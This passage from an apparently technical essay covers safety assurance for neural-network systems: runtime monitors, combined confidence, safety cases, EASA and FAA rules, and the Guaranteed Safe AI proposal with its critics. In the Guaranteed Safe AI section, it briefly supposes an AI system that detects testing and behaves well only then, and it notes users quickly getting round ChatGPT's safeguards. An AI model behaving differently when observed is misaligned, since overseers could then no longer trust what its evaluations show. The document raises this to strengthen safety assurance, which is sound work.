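No equation describes what a camera should see, so a monitor cannot check a neural network's camera images the way ModelPlex checks speeds. Engineers often instead use a detector that tests whether a new input resembles past data.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a runtime monitor based on boxes. For each test input, engineers record the network's internal features and whether its decision was correct. They group similar records and draw a box around each group. In use, the monitor accepts a decision if the features fall in a box of correct decisions and rejects it if they fall in a box of wrong ones. If the features fall outside every box, the input is unlike those recorded in testing.

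The number of records in a box limits how much the monitor can claim. One method they suggest, Hoeffding's inequality, bounds the error rate in a box with $m$ records and no errors by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. For 1,000 records and 95% confidence, this is 3.9%. The calculation for failure-free tests gives 0.3% from the same records, so a better choice of formula would help. A second estimate covers how often future inputs will fall inside the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave the combination of the two for future work, and they report no measurements of the monitor. Both estimates also assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the records, which is doubtful in just the situations where engineers most want a warning.

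An input's resemblance to the training data is at best indirect evidence about whether a bridging assumption holds. A purple lorry may be unlike anything in the training pictures, but the network can still measure its distance correctly. Black ice can look like the wet asphalt in thousands of earlier pictures, so the detector raises no alarm even though the assumption about braking is false. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) similarly point out in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* that an unfamiliar picture of a stop sign does not by itself show how far a guarantee against collisions has weakened.

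A detector's miss rate is the share of real problems it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. According to the published results of the taxiing study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, the check on internal activity missed about two-thirds of the wrong heading estimates and rejected about 11% of the correct ones. The check improved average performance, but a safety argument could not rely on it to catch a particular error.

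Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when problems are rare. Suppose the braking assumption fails on one stop in 1,000, and a monitor misses 10% of these failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other stops. In 100,000 stops, it catches 90 of the 100 failures and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. Passengers may tolerate a car that slows down at every alarm, but stopping on a motorway at every alarm would create a new hazard.

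### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A proof usually rests on several assumptions, and a monitor for one of them says little about the others. Ruchkin and colleagues combine monitors in three steps:

1. Prove the system safe under explicit assumptions, and write down which combinations of them are sufficient.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate it on recorded data. Among all the moments when a calibrated monitor gives 80%, the assumption should hold 80% of the time.
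3. Combine the estimates with a formula that matches the logic of the proof.

If the proof depends on two assumptions, the simplest formula multiplies their estimates. For the braking car, a 90% estimate that the distance reading is accurate and a 90% estimate that the tyres grip well enough give a combined confidence of 81%.

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the assumptions hold independently. When a proof needs both assumptions, independence makes little difference if the estimates are high. If each assumption has a 90% chance of holding, the probability that both hold is between 80% and 90%, however they are related. Independence matters far more when either assumption is enough, as with a backup sensor. If two sensors each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the car has no reading 1% of the time. If they always fail together, for example because both fail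 only in fog, it has no reading 10% of the time.

Ruchkin and colleagues also prove limits on the error of the combined estimate. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the largest calibration errors of the two monitors and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the variances of their outputs, the average error of the product is at most

$$\max\left(4e_1e_2,\; \sqrt{V_1V_2}+e_1+e_2+e_1e_2\right)$$

The bound requires several independence conditions and can be loose. The experiments tested the method on a mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill, and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The largest errors measured for the mountain car's two monitors were 16 and 32 percentage points, which puts the bound above 50 points. The measured average error of the product was 9 points. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

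The combined monitor predicted safety better than either monitor alone, as measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| | First monitor | Second monitor | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, AUC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Underwater vehicle, AUC | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
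| Mountain car, average error in the predicted chance of safety | 29 points | 24 points | 13 points |
| Underwater vehicle, average error in the predicted chance of safety | 11 points | 24 points | 11 points |

These scores are still low for a safety-critical alarm. The miss and false-alarm rates depend on where engineers set the threshold, so an AUC alone does not determine them. If the confidence values for safe and unsafe cases followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that missed 5% of the unsafe cases would give false alarms in about 70% of the safe cases for the mountain car and 64% for the underwater vehicle.

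The product was also overconfident by about 18 points in its worst range for both systems, so a reported 90% could mean an actual 72%. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but barely changed it for the mountain car. A formula fitted to joint recordings of both monitors removed it for the mountain car but not for the underwater vehicle. Engineers would therefore have to choose a formula for each system, and the calibration holds only while conditions resemble those in the recordings.

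### Whether a monitor can replace evidence gathered beforehand

A developer might argue that a car with a monitor needs less testing before release, because it will notice when an assumption fails. Let $v$ be the share of stops on which an assumption fails, $m$ the monitor's miss rate, and $f$ the share of alarms on which the fallback fails. If every undetected failure could cause an accident, the share of dangerous stops is at most

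$$v\,\big(m + (1-m)f\big)$$

Suppose the requirement is at most one dangerous stop in a million. Without a monitor, the team needs about three million failure-free stops to show that the system meets it. If a monitor misses 10% of the assumption's failures and the fallback fails 1% of the time, the system can meet the requirement even if the assumption fails on about nine stops in a million. The team then needs about 327,000 failure-free stops to show that the assumption fails no more often than that.

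The monitor reduces testing only if the team can justify the other two numbers, the monitor's miss rate and the fallback's failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, the monitor has to catch all of 29 independent failures. At nine failures per million stops, the car would need more than three million ordinary stops to encounter 29. The team therefore has to stage failures on a test track, with worn tyres or wet cobbles, and argue that they resemble the failures that will occur in use. Showing that the fallback fails less than 1% of the time, at the same confidence level, takes another 299 trials, all successful. The monitor thus lets the team replace millions of ordinary stops with a smaller number of deliberately difficult ones, which is worthwhile if the team knows which failures to stage.

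The fallback has to work in the conditions that caused the alarm. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can always correct a bad command, because the monitor checks the command before it reaches the brakes. Their theorem about a failure of the physical model is weaker, because it assumes that the fallback starts at the last moment before the failure and that the machine then moves as the model predicts. A real monitor detects the failure only from its effects, by which time that moment has passed and the model is already in doubt.

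The braking car has this problem. By the time the speed reading of 19.7 m/s shows a deceleration of 3 m/s², the obstacle is about 38 m away and the car needs roughly 65 m more to stop. It is already braking as hard as it can, so switching to a fallback would not help. A useful monitor would have to detect the poor grip earlier, perhaps from wheel slip during gentle braking, and slow the car before any obstacle appears. A car decelerating at 3 m/s² can stop within 36 m from 14.7 m/s (53 km/h). The team then needs evidence that measurements during gentle braking predict the grip available in hard braking, and that the grip does not change between the measurement and the obstacle.

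## How safety cases and regulators combine the evidence

The braking car's proof depends on assumptions about its tyres, its camera, its computer and the roads it will drive on, and engineers have partial evidence for each. Before they can rely on the proof, they have to work out how much the remaining doubt matters.

### The arithmetic of doubt

Let $F$ be the event that the car fails on its next stop, and $A$ the event that all the proof's assumptions hold. Then

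$$P(F) = P(F\mid A)\,P(A) + P(F\mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A) \;\le\; P(F\mid A) + P(\text{not } A)$$

The inequality comes from replacing $P(A)$ and $P(F\mid \text{not } A)$ with 1, the largest value either can have.

Suppose the proof and the hardware's reliability figures support a failure probability of one in a billion if the assumptions hold, and the engineers are 99% confident that they do. In the worst case, where the system always fails if an assumption is false, the failure probability is about one in a hundred. A better proof that supported one in a trillion would barely change that figure, but raising the confidence to 99.9% would cut it tenfold. Five assumptions with 1% doubt each can leave a total doubt of 5%. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright published a version of this worst-case argument in a 2007 paper on the role of confidence in dependability cases.

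The bound is too pessimistic when a false assumption rarely leads to an accident. If a false assumption about the tyres would cause a collision on only one stop in 1,000, a 1% chance that the assumption is false adds one in 100,000 to the failure probability. A monitor with a working fallback lowers that figure further.

It is also too pessimistic once the car has been driving for a while. If a false assumption made every stop fail, one successful stop would rule it out. Suppose instead that it makes a fraction $c$ of stops fail. The car then completes $n$ stops without a failure with probability $(1-c)^n$, and a 1% doubt adds roughly

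$$0.01\,c\,(1-c)^n$$

to the probability that the next stop fails. This is largest when $c = 1/(n+1)$. After 2,995 failure-free stops, it is at most about 1.2 in a million, whatever the value of $c$. The calculation requires independent, representative stops and an unchanged car.

The same tests barely help when assessing a whole fleet. A false assumption that causes one collision in about 170,000 stops would probably survive the 2,995 tests and almost certainly cause a collision in the next million stops. In the worst case, the probability of at least one collision in those million stops is still 0.98%. The tests can therefore reassure a passenger deciding about the next trip more than a regulator approving the design for years of use.

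### A safety case for the braking car

Writing out a safety case makes these doubts visible. For the braking car, the claim might be that it stops short of a stationary obstacle on at least 999 stops in 1,000 within its operational design domain. The proof shows that the modelled car stops within 36 m of the point where full braking starts. The rest of a short safety case could look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Known counter-evidence |
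|---|---|---|
| The proof covers the conditions the car will meet | Recordings that include all 160 pairs of listed conditions | The list omits black ice |
| The camera network overestimates distance by at most 5% | No violation in 299 independent runs | The largest errors all came with low sun |
| Real stops are at most 2.6 m longer than modelled ones | A 95% conformal bound from 99 stops | All 99 took place in summer |
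| The program in the car matches the network in the proof | Agreement on 2,995 inputs | The supplier plans to replace the GPU library |

Each row looks reasonable alone, but together the errors can exceed the 4 m margin. The car starts to brake when it estimates 40 m. With a 5% overestimate, the true distance is 38.1 m, and the car can travel another metre before the next frame arrives. That leaves 37.1 m for a stop that may take 38.6 m. The team that measured the stops compared its 2.6 m with the full 4 m and had no reason to worry. Starting to brake at an estimated 42 m would solve the problem, but the engineers would have to show that the network detects obstacles accurately at that distance and prove that it commands full braking there.

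The probabilities don't match the claim either. The evidence allows the camera assumption to fail on up to 1% of runs, the braking assumption on 5% of stops and the program on 0.1% of inputs. If each run contains one stop and one such input, an assumption could fail on about 6% of stops, whereas the claim allows a failure on 0.1%. Most of these failures would not cause a collision, because only large errors in the wrong direction would do so. But the table doesn't show how often such errors occur, so the case does not support its claim.

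### AMLAS and Assurance 2.0

Engineers writing a real safety case need some protection against forgetting a row of the table. AMLAS, a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, takes them through six stages:

1. Describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements depend on the network.
2. Turn those into requirements that someone can measure, such as "overestimates distance by at most 5%".
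3. Specify the data, collect them and check them.
4. Train the network and justify the choices made along the way.
5. Verify the network by proof, or by tests on data that the developers have not seen.
6. Install the network and check that it still meets its requirements in the complete system.

Each stage has a template argument, which the engineers fill in with evidence. If they find a problem at one stage, they return to an earlier one. In AMLAS, a formal proof counts as evidence only for stage 5. The vancomycin network, for example, has a proof against overdose for stage 5, but its specification would fail stage 2 because nobody required the dose to treat the infection.

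Under AMLAS, engineers decide how much evidence is enough. A team could fill in every template and still have a weak case, especially if they looked only for evidence in favour. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby try to prevent this with Assurance 2.0, which they set out in a 2020 manifesto. They want each step of the argument to be logically valid, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims below it are. Any doubt must then be about a stated claim or a piece of evidence, rather than the reasoning that connects them.

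They also want evidence that distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss, due to I. J. Good, compares how probable the evidence $E$ is if the claim $C$ is true with how probable it is if $C$ is false:

$$\log \frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose the claim that real stops are at most 2.6 m longer than modelled ones could be false only because worn tyres slip on wet cobbles. A hundred more stops on dry asphalt would then come out the same whether or not the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the stops provide no evidence about the claim. Twenty stops with worn tyres on wet cobbles would provide strong evidence, because if half of such stops broke the limit, the chance that all 20 would stay within it is about one in a million.

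A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence for it might not support it. Every entry in the table's last column is a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to search deliberately for defeaters and keep a record of each, including those they have resolved. Engineers can answer a defeater with new evidence, as with winter stops, or change the system or the claim so that the defeater no longer applies, such as by excluding icy roads from the operational design domain. The car then needs to recognise ice, and the claim that it can do so has its own defeaters. Engineers may accept a defeater they cannot resolve as a residual doubt, but they have to say so and explain why the risk is tolerable.

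### Whether confidence should be a number

Specialists disagree about whether to calculate a confidence figure for a whole safety case. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods and found little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results in practice. They also constructed cases in which the methods give implausible results. Advocates had mostly offered a worked example with a sensible-looking answer, which is a poor test of whether a method can detect bad arguments.

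Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle position in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). They argue that no single measure can express confidence in a case, and that an assessor should first ask whether the argument is sound and how each defeater was handled. They allow assessors to assign probabilities to the evidence and even to use these to calculate a probability for the main claim, but a high result does not make up for a gap in the argument.

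Assessors need the doubt bound to compare the safety case with a requirement such as one failure in 1,000. But the bound is dangerous because few assessors could explain why they were 99% confident in an assumption rather than 99.9%, and that choice changes the bound tenfold. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding which assumption to test next than for deciding whether the car is safe. For a requirement of one failure in a billion, it isn't useful for either decision, because no assessor could justify a doubt that small.

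### What EASA asks for

Civil aviation largely avoids this difficulty by not requiring a failure probability for software. Engineers assign each item of software or hardware an item development assurance level (IDAL). Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic and level D where its effects would be minor, and levels closer to A require more thorough development and checking. The standards for conventional software assume that engineers can trace each part of a program to a written requirement, but nobody can trace the weights of a neural network this way.

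EASA's answer is learning assurance, meaning planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the trained network generalises and is robust. The agency set out objectives for it in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. EASA describes them as a first usable set and not yet as definitive guidance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, go through several of them. The table adds what each would mean for the braking car:

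| Objective | What the applicant has to do | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define data-quality requirements and verify the data against them | Show that the recordings include wet cobbles and that the distance readings are right |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and apply them to independent data that reflect real use | Count overestimates above 5% on new recordings |
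| LM-04 | Give quantifiable bounds on generalisation | Limit how much worse the network can be on new pictures |
| LM-06 | Show that converting the trained network for use does not degrade it | Compare the compressed network with the original |

Further objectives concern the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained network. EASA has investigated formal methods as a way to meet them. A proof that small changes to a picture never alter the braking decision would be evidence that the trained network is stable. It would not show that the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that retraining on slightly different data gives a similar network.

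LM-04 is probably the hardest objective in the table, because bounds from learning theory are usually far too loose for a safety claim. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, and note that MLEAP investigated practical ways to do it.

A larger gap lies between the objectives and the assumptions of a proof. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into learning assurance, and that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods to use. An applicant who knows that the camera may overestimate by 5% thus has an objective to meet, but no official method for deriving the 5% from the car's 4 m margin.

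EASA also limits where the objectives can be used. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none in items at level A or B. Calling the network a small part of a larger system does not lower its level. An aircraft system whose failure could kill people, as the braking network's could, would probably fall outside these limits however good its proof.

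### Rules that are still drafts

In November 2025, EASA began to turn this guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA wants a framework that will serve the aviation domains named in the Act first and could later extend to others. The notice's full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), also includes acceptable means of compliance, which are methods EASA would recognise as meeting a specification. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first of two stages, with a three-month comment period, and says it covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them.

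EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, to apply the framework to individual domains. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the first proposal among its recent work but not the second, which suggests that EASA had not yet published the second. The paper also reports no final version of the first. In it, EASA suggests questions that authorities can already put to applicants, including whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, how that evidence connects to the safety assessment, and how the applicant will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

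The proposed third issue, published in June 2026, extends the concept paper to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and to operations where no person may be present. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the proposal until 12 August.

Companies also want an industry standard that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic would accept, as they accept DO-178C for conventional software. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, and SAE International, its American counterpart, is writing one under two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. Its planned publication date has slipped repeatedly. An earlier EUROCAE listing gave the end of 2025. In August 2025, the committee opened a draft for comment (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's current listing,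 *WG-114*, still shows a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents due in June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the standard's first edition covers only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on the hardest cases, levels A and B. They also report that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed network. The FAA would prefer applicants to state requirements for six measurable characteristics, including the expected error, the sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of the data, and then show that the installed system meets those requirements.

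The FAA's concern is serious for anyone relying on a proof. A careful process makes errors less likely, but a bridging assumption is about a particular network in a particular machine, and it can be false even when the process is exemplary. If developers tuned the network on the test data, however, only a record of the process would show it, not measurements of the finished product.

While the rules are unfinished, regulators decide case by case. The FAA and Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft equipment, agreed on how to certify a compact neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. They deliberately chose an easy case, since the network is at level D and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins described the network's operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results, and the FAA approved this as a means of compliance. The case shows that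 existing procedures can accommodate a neural network, but not how they would treat one whose mistakes a pilot could not correct.

### ForMuLA: proofs about a bearing

EASA and the same company had already tried formal verification on an industrial network. Their ForMuLA project, whose report came out in April 2023, used a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error does not immediately endanger a flight.

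EASA reports that formal methods could assess the network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains the first two in terms of the inputs. Stability concerns small changes around the training data, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. If $f$ is the network's estimate, a stability property has the form

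$$|x - x'| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is a known input and $x'$ any other input within a distance $\delta$ of it. Cofer also lists monotonicity. For a bearing, a natural version is that readings showing more wear must never lead to a longer estimated life. This is a better specification than stability alone, because it expresses something an engineer knows about bearings.

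A network can satisfy all three properties and still be inaccurate. One that estimated "100 hours" for every bearing would be stable, robust and monotonic, because its estimate would never change and so would never rise with wear. To trust the real network, an airline would need to compare its estimates with the lives of actual bearings, preferably ones that ran until they failed. The airline would also need evidence that the sensors work and that the bearings in the data resemble those in its own fleet.

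The ForMuLA team also used statistical methods to assess the quality of the data, since proofs could not supply all of this evidence. EASA concluded that the verification tools needed further development before they could handle networks with many inputs. ForMuLA is good evidence that formal verification can contribute to several of EASA's objectives. But it supplies only part of the case that the network predicts the life of a bearing, and the proofs are not the most important part of that case.

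### Standards for road vehicles

Two documents would apply more directly to the braking car. The first, ISO/PAS 8800, was published by the International Organization for Standardization in December 2024 and covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults such as a broken sensor, and ISO 21448, which deals with harm from systems in which nothing is broken, such as a camera network that overestimates distance in low sun. Like AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 takes developers from safety requirements through data, training and testing to monitoring in use, and has them argue that the evidence is sufficient. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a form that ISO uses for documents that have not gone through the full process for an international standard.

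UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous vehicle, and its central requirement is a safety case. It has long lists of topics that the case must address, which can serve as defeaters, but it prescribes no particular test and sets no pass mark. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show during use whether a claim in the case still holds. For the braking car, one indicator could count the stops that were more than 2.6 m longer than the model predicted. If the count rises above what the case allows, that part of the case is wrong, even if no car has hit anything.

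Neither document specifies how much evidence a developer needs to justify the assumptions of a proof. Their advantage over EASA's current position is that they don't bar levels A and B, so a company can use them for a system that could kill people. The same freedom is also a weakness, because much depends on who assesses the case and whether that person can reject it.

### When the proof is worth having

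A sceptic could object that this effort makes the proof redundant. To justify the proof's assumptions, the engineers have to drive the car, measure how it stops and record its camera images. If they do that thoroughly enough, they can judge the car's safety by counting collisions instead.

The sceptic is right about the short safety case above, which allows one failure in 1,000 stops. For the three measured assumptions to support that figure, each could fail on no more than about one stop in 3,000, and showing this would take almost 9,000 failure-free trials per assumption. Testing the complete car would take 2,995 failure-free stops. If counting failures is the only evidence for the assumptions, testing the whole system takes fewer trials and relies on fewer assumptions.

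The proof becomes useful when a different kind of evidence supports its assumptions. Physics limits how much the stopping distance can change between two surfaces, and a brake manufacturer may have decades of records. Suppose such evidence justifies 99% confidence in the assumptions, and the car then completes 2,995 stops without a failure. By the calculation at the start of this section, the chance that the next stop fails is at most about 1.2 in a million, or about 13 in a million if confidence in the assumptions is only 90%. From the tests alone, an observer who started with no opinion about the failure rate would estimate a much higher chance, about one in 3,000.

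The search for a proof can also reveal failures that random tests miss, as it did for the neural driver on the simulated highway. Cofer describes a similar result for a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Using Marabou, the verifier that checked the vancomycin network, he and two colleagues confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. They also found that it fails to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Testing that encounter would have exposed the problem too, but the verifier found it without anyone having to think of that test.

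A proof and a measurement can together bound a network's error between tested points. Suppose the bearing network's estimate is 5 hours off for one bearing whose true life is known, and a verifier proves that the estimate changes by at most 3 hours for any readings within a certain distance of that bearing's. If the true lives of bearings with readings that close differ from that bearing's by at most 4 hours, the network's error for any of them is at most $5+3+4 = 12$ hours. The 5 comes from the test and the 3 from the proof, but the 4 is a bridging assumption that needs evidence about bearings. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents work at Collins with the same aim of bounding generalisation error mathematically instead of statistically.

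For a small network, dense testing can provide nearly the same assurance as formal verification. Cofer accepts it, along with formal methods and ordinary mathematical reasoning, as a possible way to show that a network with a few simple sensor inputs has no unintended behaviour. A network with four inputs and 201 test values for each has about 1.6 billion combinations, which one processor can test in 45 hours at a tenth of a millisecond each. A fifth input with 201 values extends the run to more than a year. In the extreme case, a Safety Net restricts the inputs to points that engineers have already checked, so they don't need to prove anything about the values in between.

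Software changes strengthen the case for proof. A company that retrained its braking controller every month and tested each version on the road would need 35,940 stops a year. With a proof, it could reuse its tyre and brake measurements and rerun only the verifier for each version. It would still have to repeat the camera tests whenever it retrained the perception network, although it could replay many of the old recordings.

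The proof adds least when the property it establishes differs most from the one that matters. For example, a proof that the network's output is stable under tiny changes to each pixel does not become a claim about collisions, however strong the evidence for its assumptions. Engineers who can prove only this kind of stability would do better to spend the money on recordings made in winter.

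## Learned world models for general-purpose AI

A proof that a general-purpose AI system is safe needs a much broader world model than a proof about the braking car. The car performs one task, and engineers can measure the tyres, brakes and cameras it depends on. A general-purpose system might repair a company's software and also order laboratory supplies, with results that depend on computers, molecules and people.

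*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, and describes a design for producing them.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The design has three parts. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. A safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The AI system cannot act until the verifier approves its output, so nobody needs to understand how the AI system itself works.

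One of their examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before anyone makes them. The world model relates the structure of molecules to disease, and the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin. A sequence passes only if its risk of harmful use is provably below a conservative limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is too weak for such systems, because its conclusions hold only if real use resembles the tests. A capable AI system might detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. Attackers also look for inputs that nobody tested. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

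A verifier with a wrong world model can approve a harmful output. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it successfully. The last column applies their scale to the braking car:

| Level | World model | Example for the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | A network that learns to brake from recordings of human drivers |
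| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera picture |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | A program that proposes formulas for braking and gives each a probability |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The same formulas after brake engineers have checked every term |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | A tyre model derived from the physics of rubber and water |
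| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | A rule about commands alone, such as never braking and accelerating together |

Two of Dalrymple and colleagues' requirements count against the black-box simulator at Level 1. First, people have to trust the world model, ideally by understanding it, but nobody can read the assumptions in millions of weights. Second, the model has to indicate high uncertainty where it lacks data, but many machine-learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such situations to be common, because powerful AI will change the world it acts in.

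One of their alternatives, at Level 2, keeps many theories instead of a single prediction. If $T$ is a theory and $D$ the data, Bayes' rule gives each theory the probability

$$P(T\mid D) = \frac{P(D\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(D)}$$

Suppose all the car's recorded stops took place on dry roads. In one theory, grip never depends on speed. In another, it collapses on standing water above 60 km/h. Both theories predict the dry stops equally well, so if the second had a 5% probability relative to the first before the stops were recorded, it still does afterwards. The verifier must therefore allow for a 5% chance that the car cannot stop on a flooded motorway. A single network trained on the same stops could predict a normal stop there without indicating that the prediction is uncertain.

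Computing these probabilities exactly is usually infeasible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to draw theories with approximately the right probabilities, and they expect the approximation to improve with more computation. To validate a trained network, they would check whether it gives enough probability to models from the scientific literature. If it gave almost none to the textbook account of aquaplaning, engineers would know something was wrong. But passing this check provides little evidence about effects that no scientist has modelled, and the check does not compare predictions with real stops.

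### Whether the world is too complicated to model

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) sets out the main objection, starting from the premise that a proof is about symbols rather than the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The results showed that bugs in the program would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

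He then argues that the most serious AI threats involve systems too complex to model. He says a computer would have to simulate a new virus and a whole human body for years to predict exactly how the virus affects people. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, agrees that modeling the biology is far beyond the state of the art, and says that scientists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA. A model of a chatbot's effects would have to predict what any reader might do with an answer.

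Even a perfect model would need measurements of its starting conditions. Dickson points out that Google's scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Mapping a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon. AI is getting better at proving theorems, but he sees much less evidence that it can supply the missing models and measurements. He adds that a buyer would need continuous physical inspection to know that a DNA machine is the one described in its proof, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. He concludes that in the near term we can hope, at best, for guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

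Dickson is right that the guarantee is about a model, and the proposal's defenders accept this. The same is true of the braking car, whose model only has to be adequate for the proof. His case therefore depends mainly on whether a safety proof needs the detailed simulations and measurements he describes.

### Conservative models and narrower questions

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered Dickson and other critics in an essay called *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her central reply is that a safety proof needs a sound model, which may be vague as long as it never excludes something that can really happen. Let $f(x)$ be the real state that follows state $x$, $a(x)$ a simplified description of $x$, and $g$ a function that returns every description the model allows next. In its simplest form, soundness means that

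$$a(f(x)) \in g(a(x)) \quad \text{for every state } x$$

A model that specifies only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees can satisfy this requirement without predicting the temperature. It also doesn't need a complete list of starting conditions, as long as the limit holds for all of them.

But a conservative model can rule out too much. Suppose the engineers know only that the friction between tyre and road lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A car at 72 km/h could need about 204 m to stop, and it would have to slow to 30 km/h to be sure of stopping within 36 m. The model is sound and the car is still usable, but the model's lack of detail has more than halved the car's speed.

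The drawback may be far greater for human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest allowing a set of possible reactions. If the set includes every possible reaction, it includes a reader doing something terrible after any message, so the verifier can never approve one. If engineers remove the unlikely reactions, they need evidence that those reactions will not occur. One reader of Ammann's essay asked how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology, and another dismissed the idea that useful sound models are feasible. Their objection is stronger than Dickson's demand for complete simulations, because it applies even to a model that leaves out almost every detail.

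A narrower specification avoids some of this difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the verifier can compare strings of letters without simulating a body, but the proof doesn't protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list. Their more ambitious example, which limits the risk from any sequence, needs a model of disease, so Dickson's objection applies to it.

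The two sides agree most about software. A world model for safely translating a program from one language to another has to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, because the rest of the problem is already symbolic. Dickson supports verifying the code that runs power plants and water systems. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though he doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Software verification still relies on assumptions about the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have defeated formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of chips.

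### Putting the doubt into the guarantee

Dickson also criticises advocates for promising failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the proposal has no such requirement, because a specification can itself allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the model could enter the result. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and the proof covers $n$ steps, the real system meets the specification with probability at least

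$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

This makes the assumption visible and shows how accurate the model has to be. An AI system that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. For a 99% guarantee over the day, the model can be wrong on at most about one step in 8.6 million. The formula provides no way to measure $\epsilon$, and doubt about its value limits how far the guarantee can be trusted, as it did for the car.

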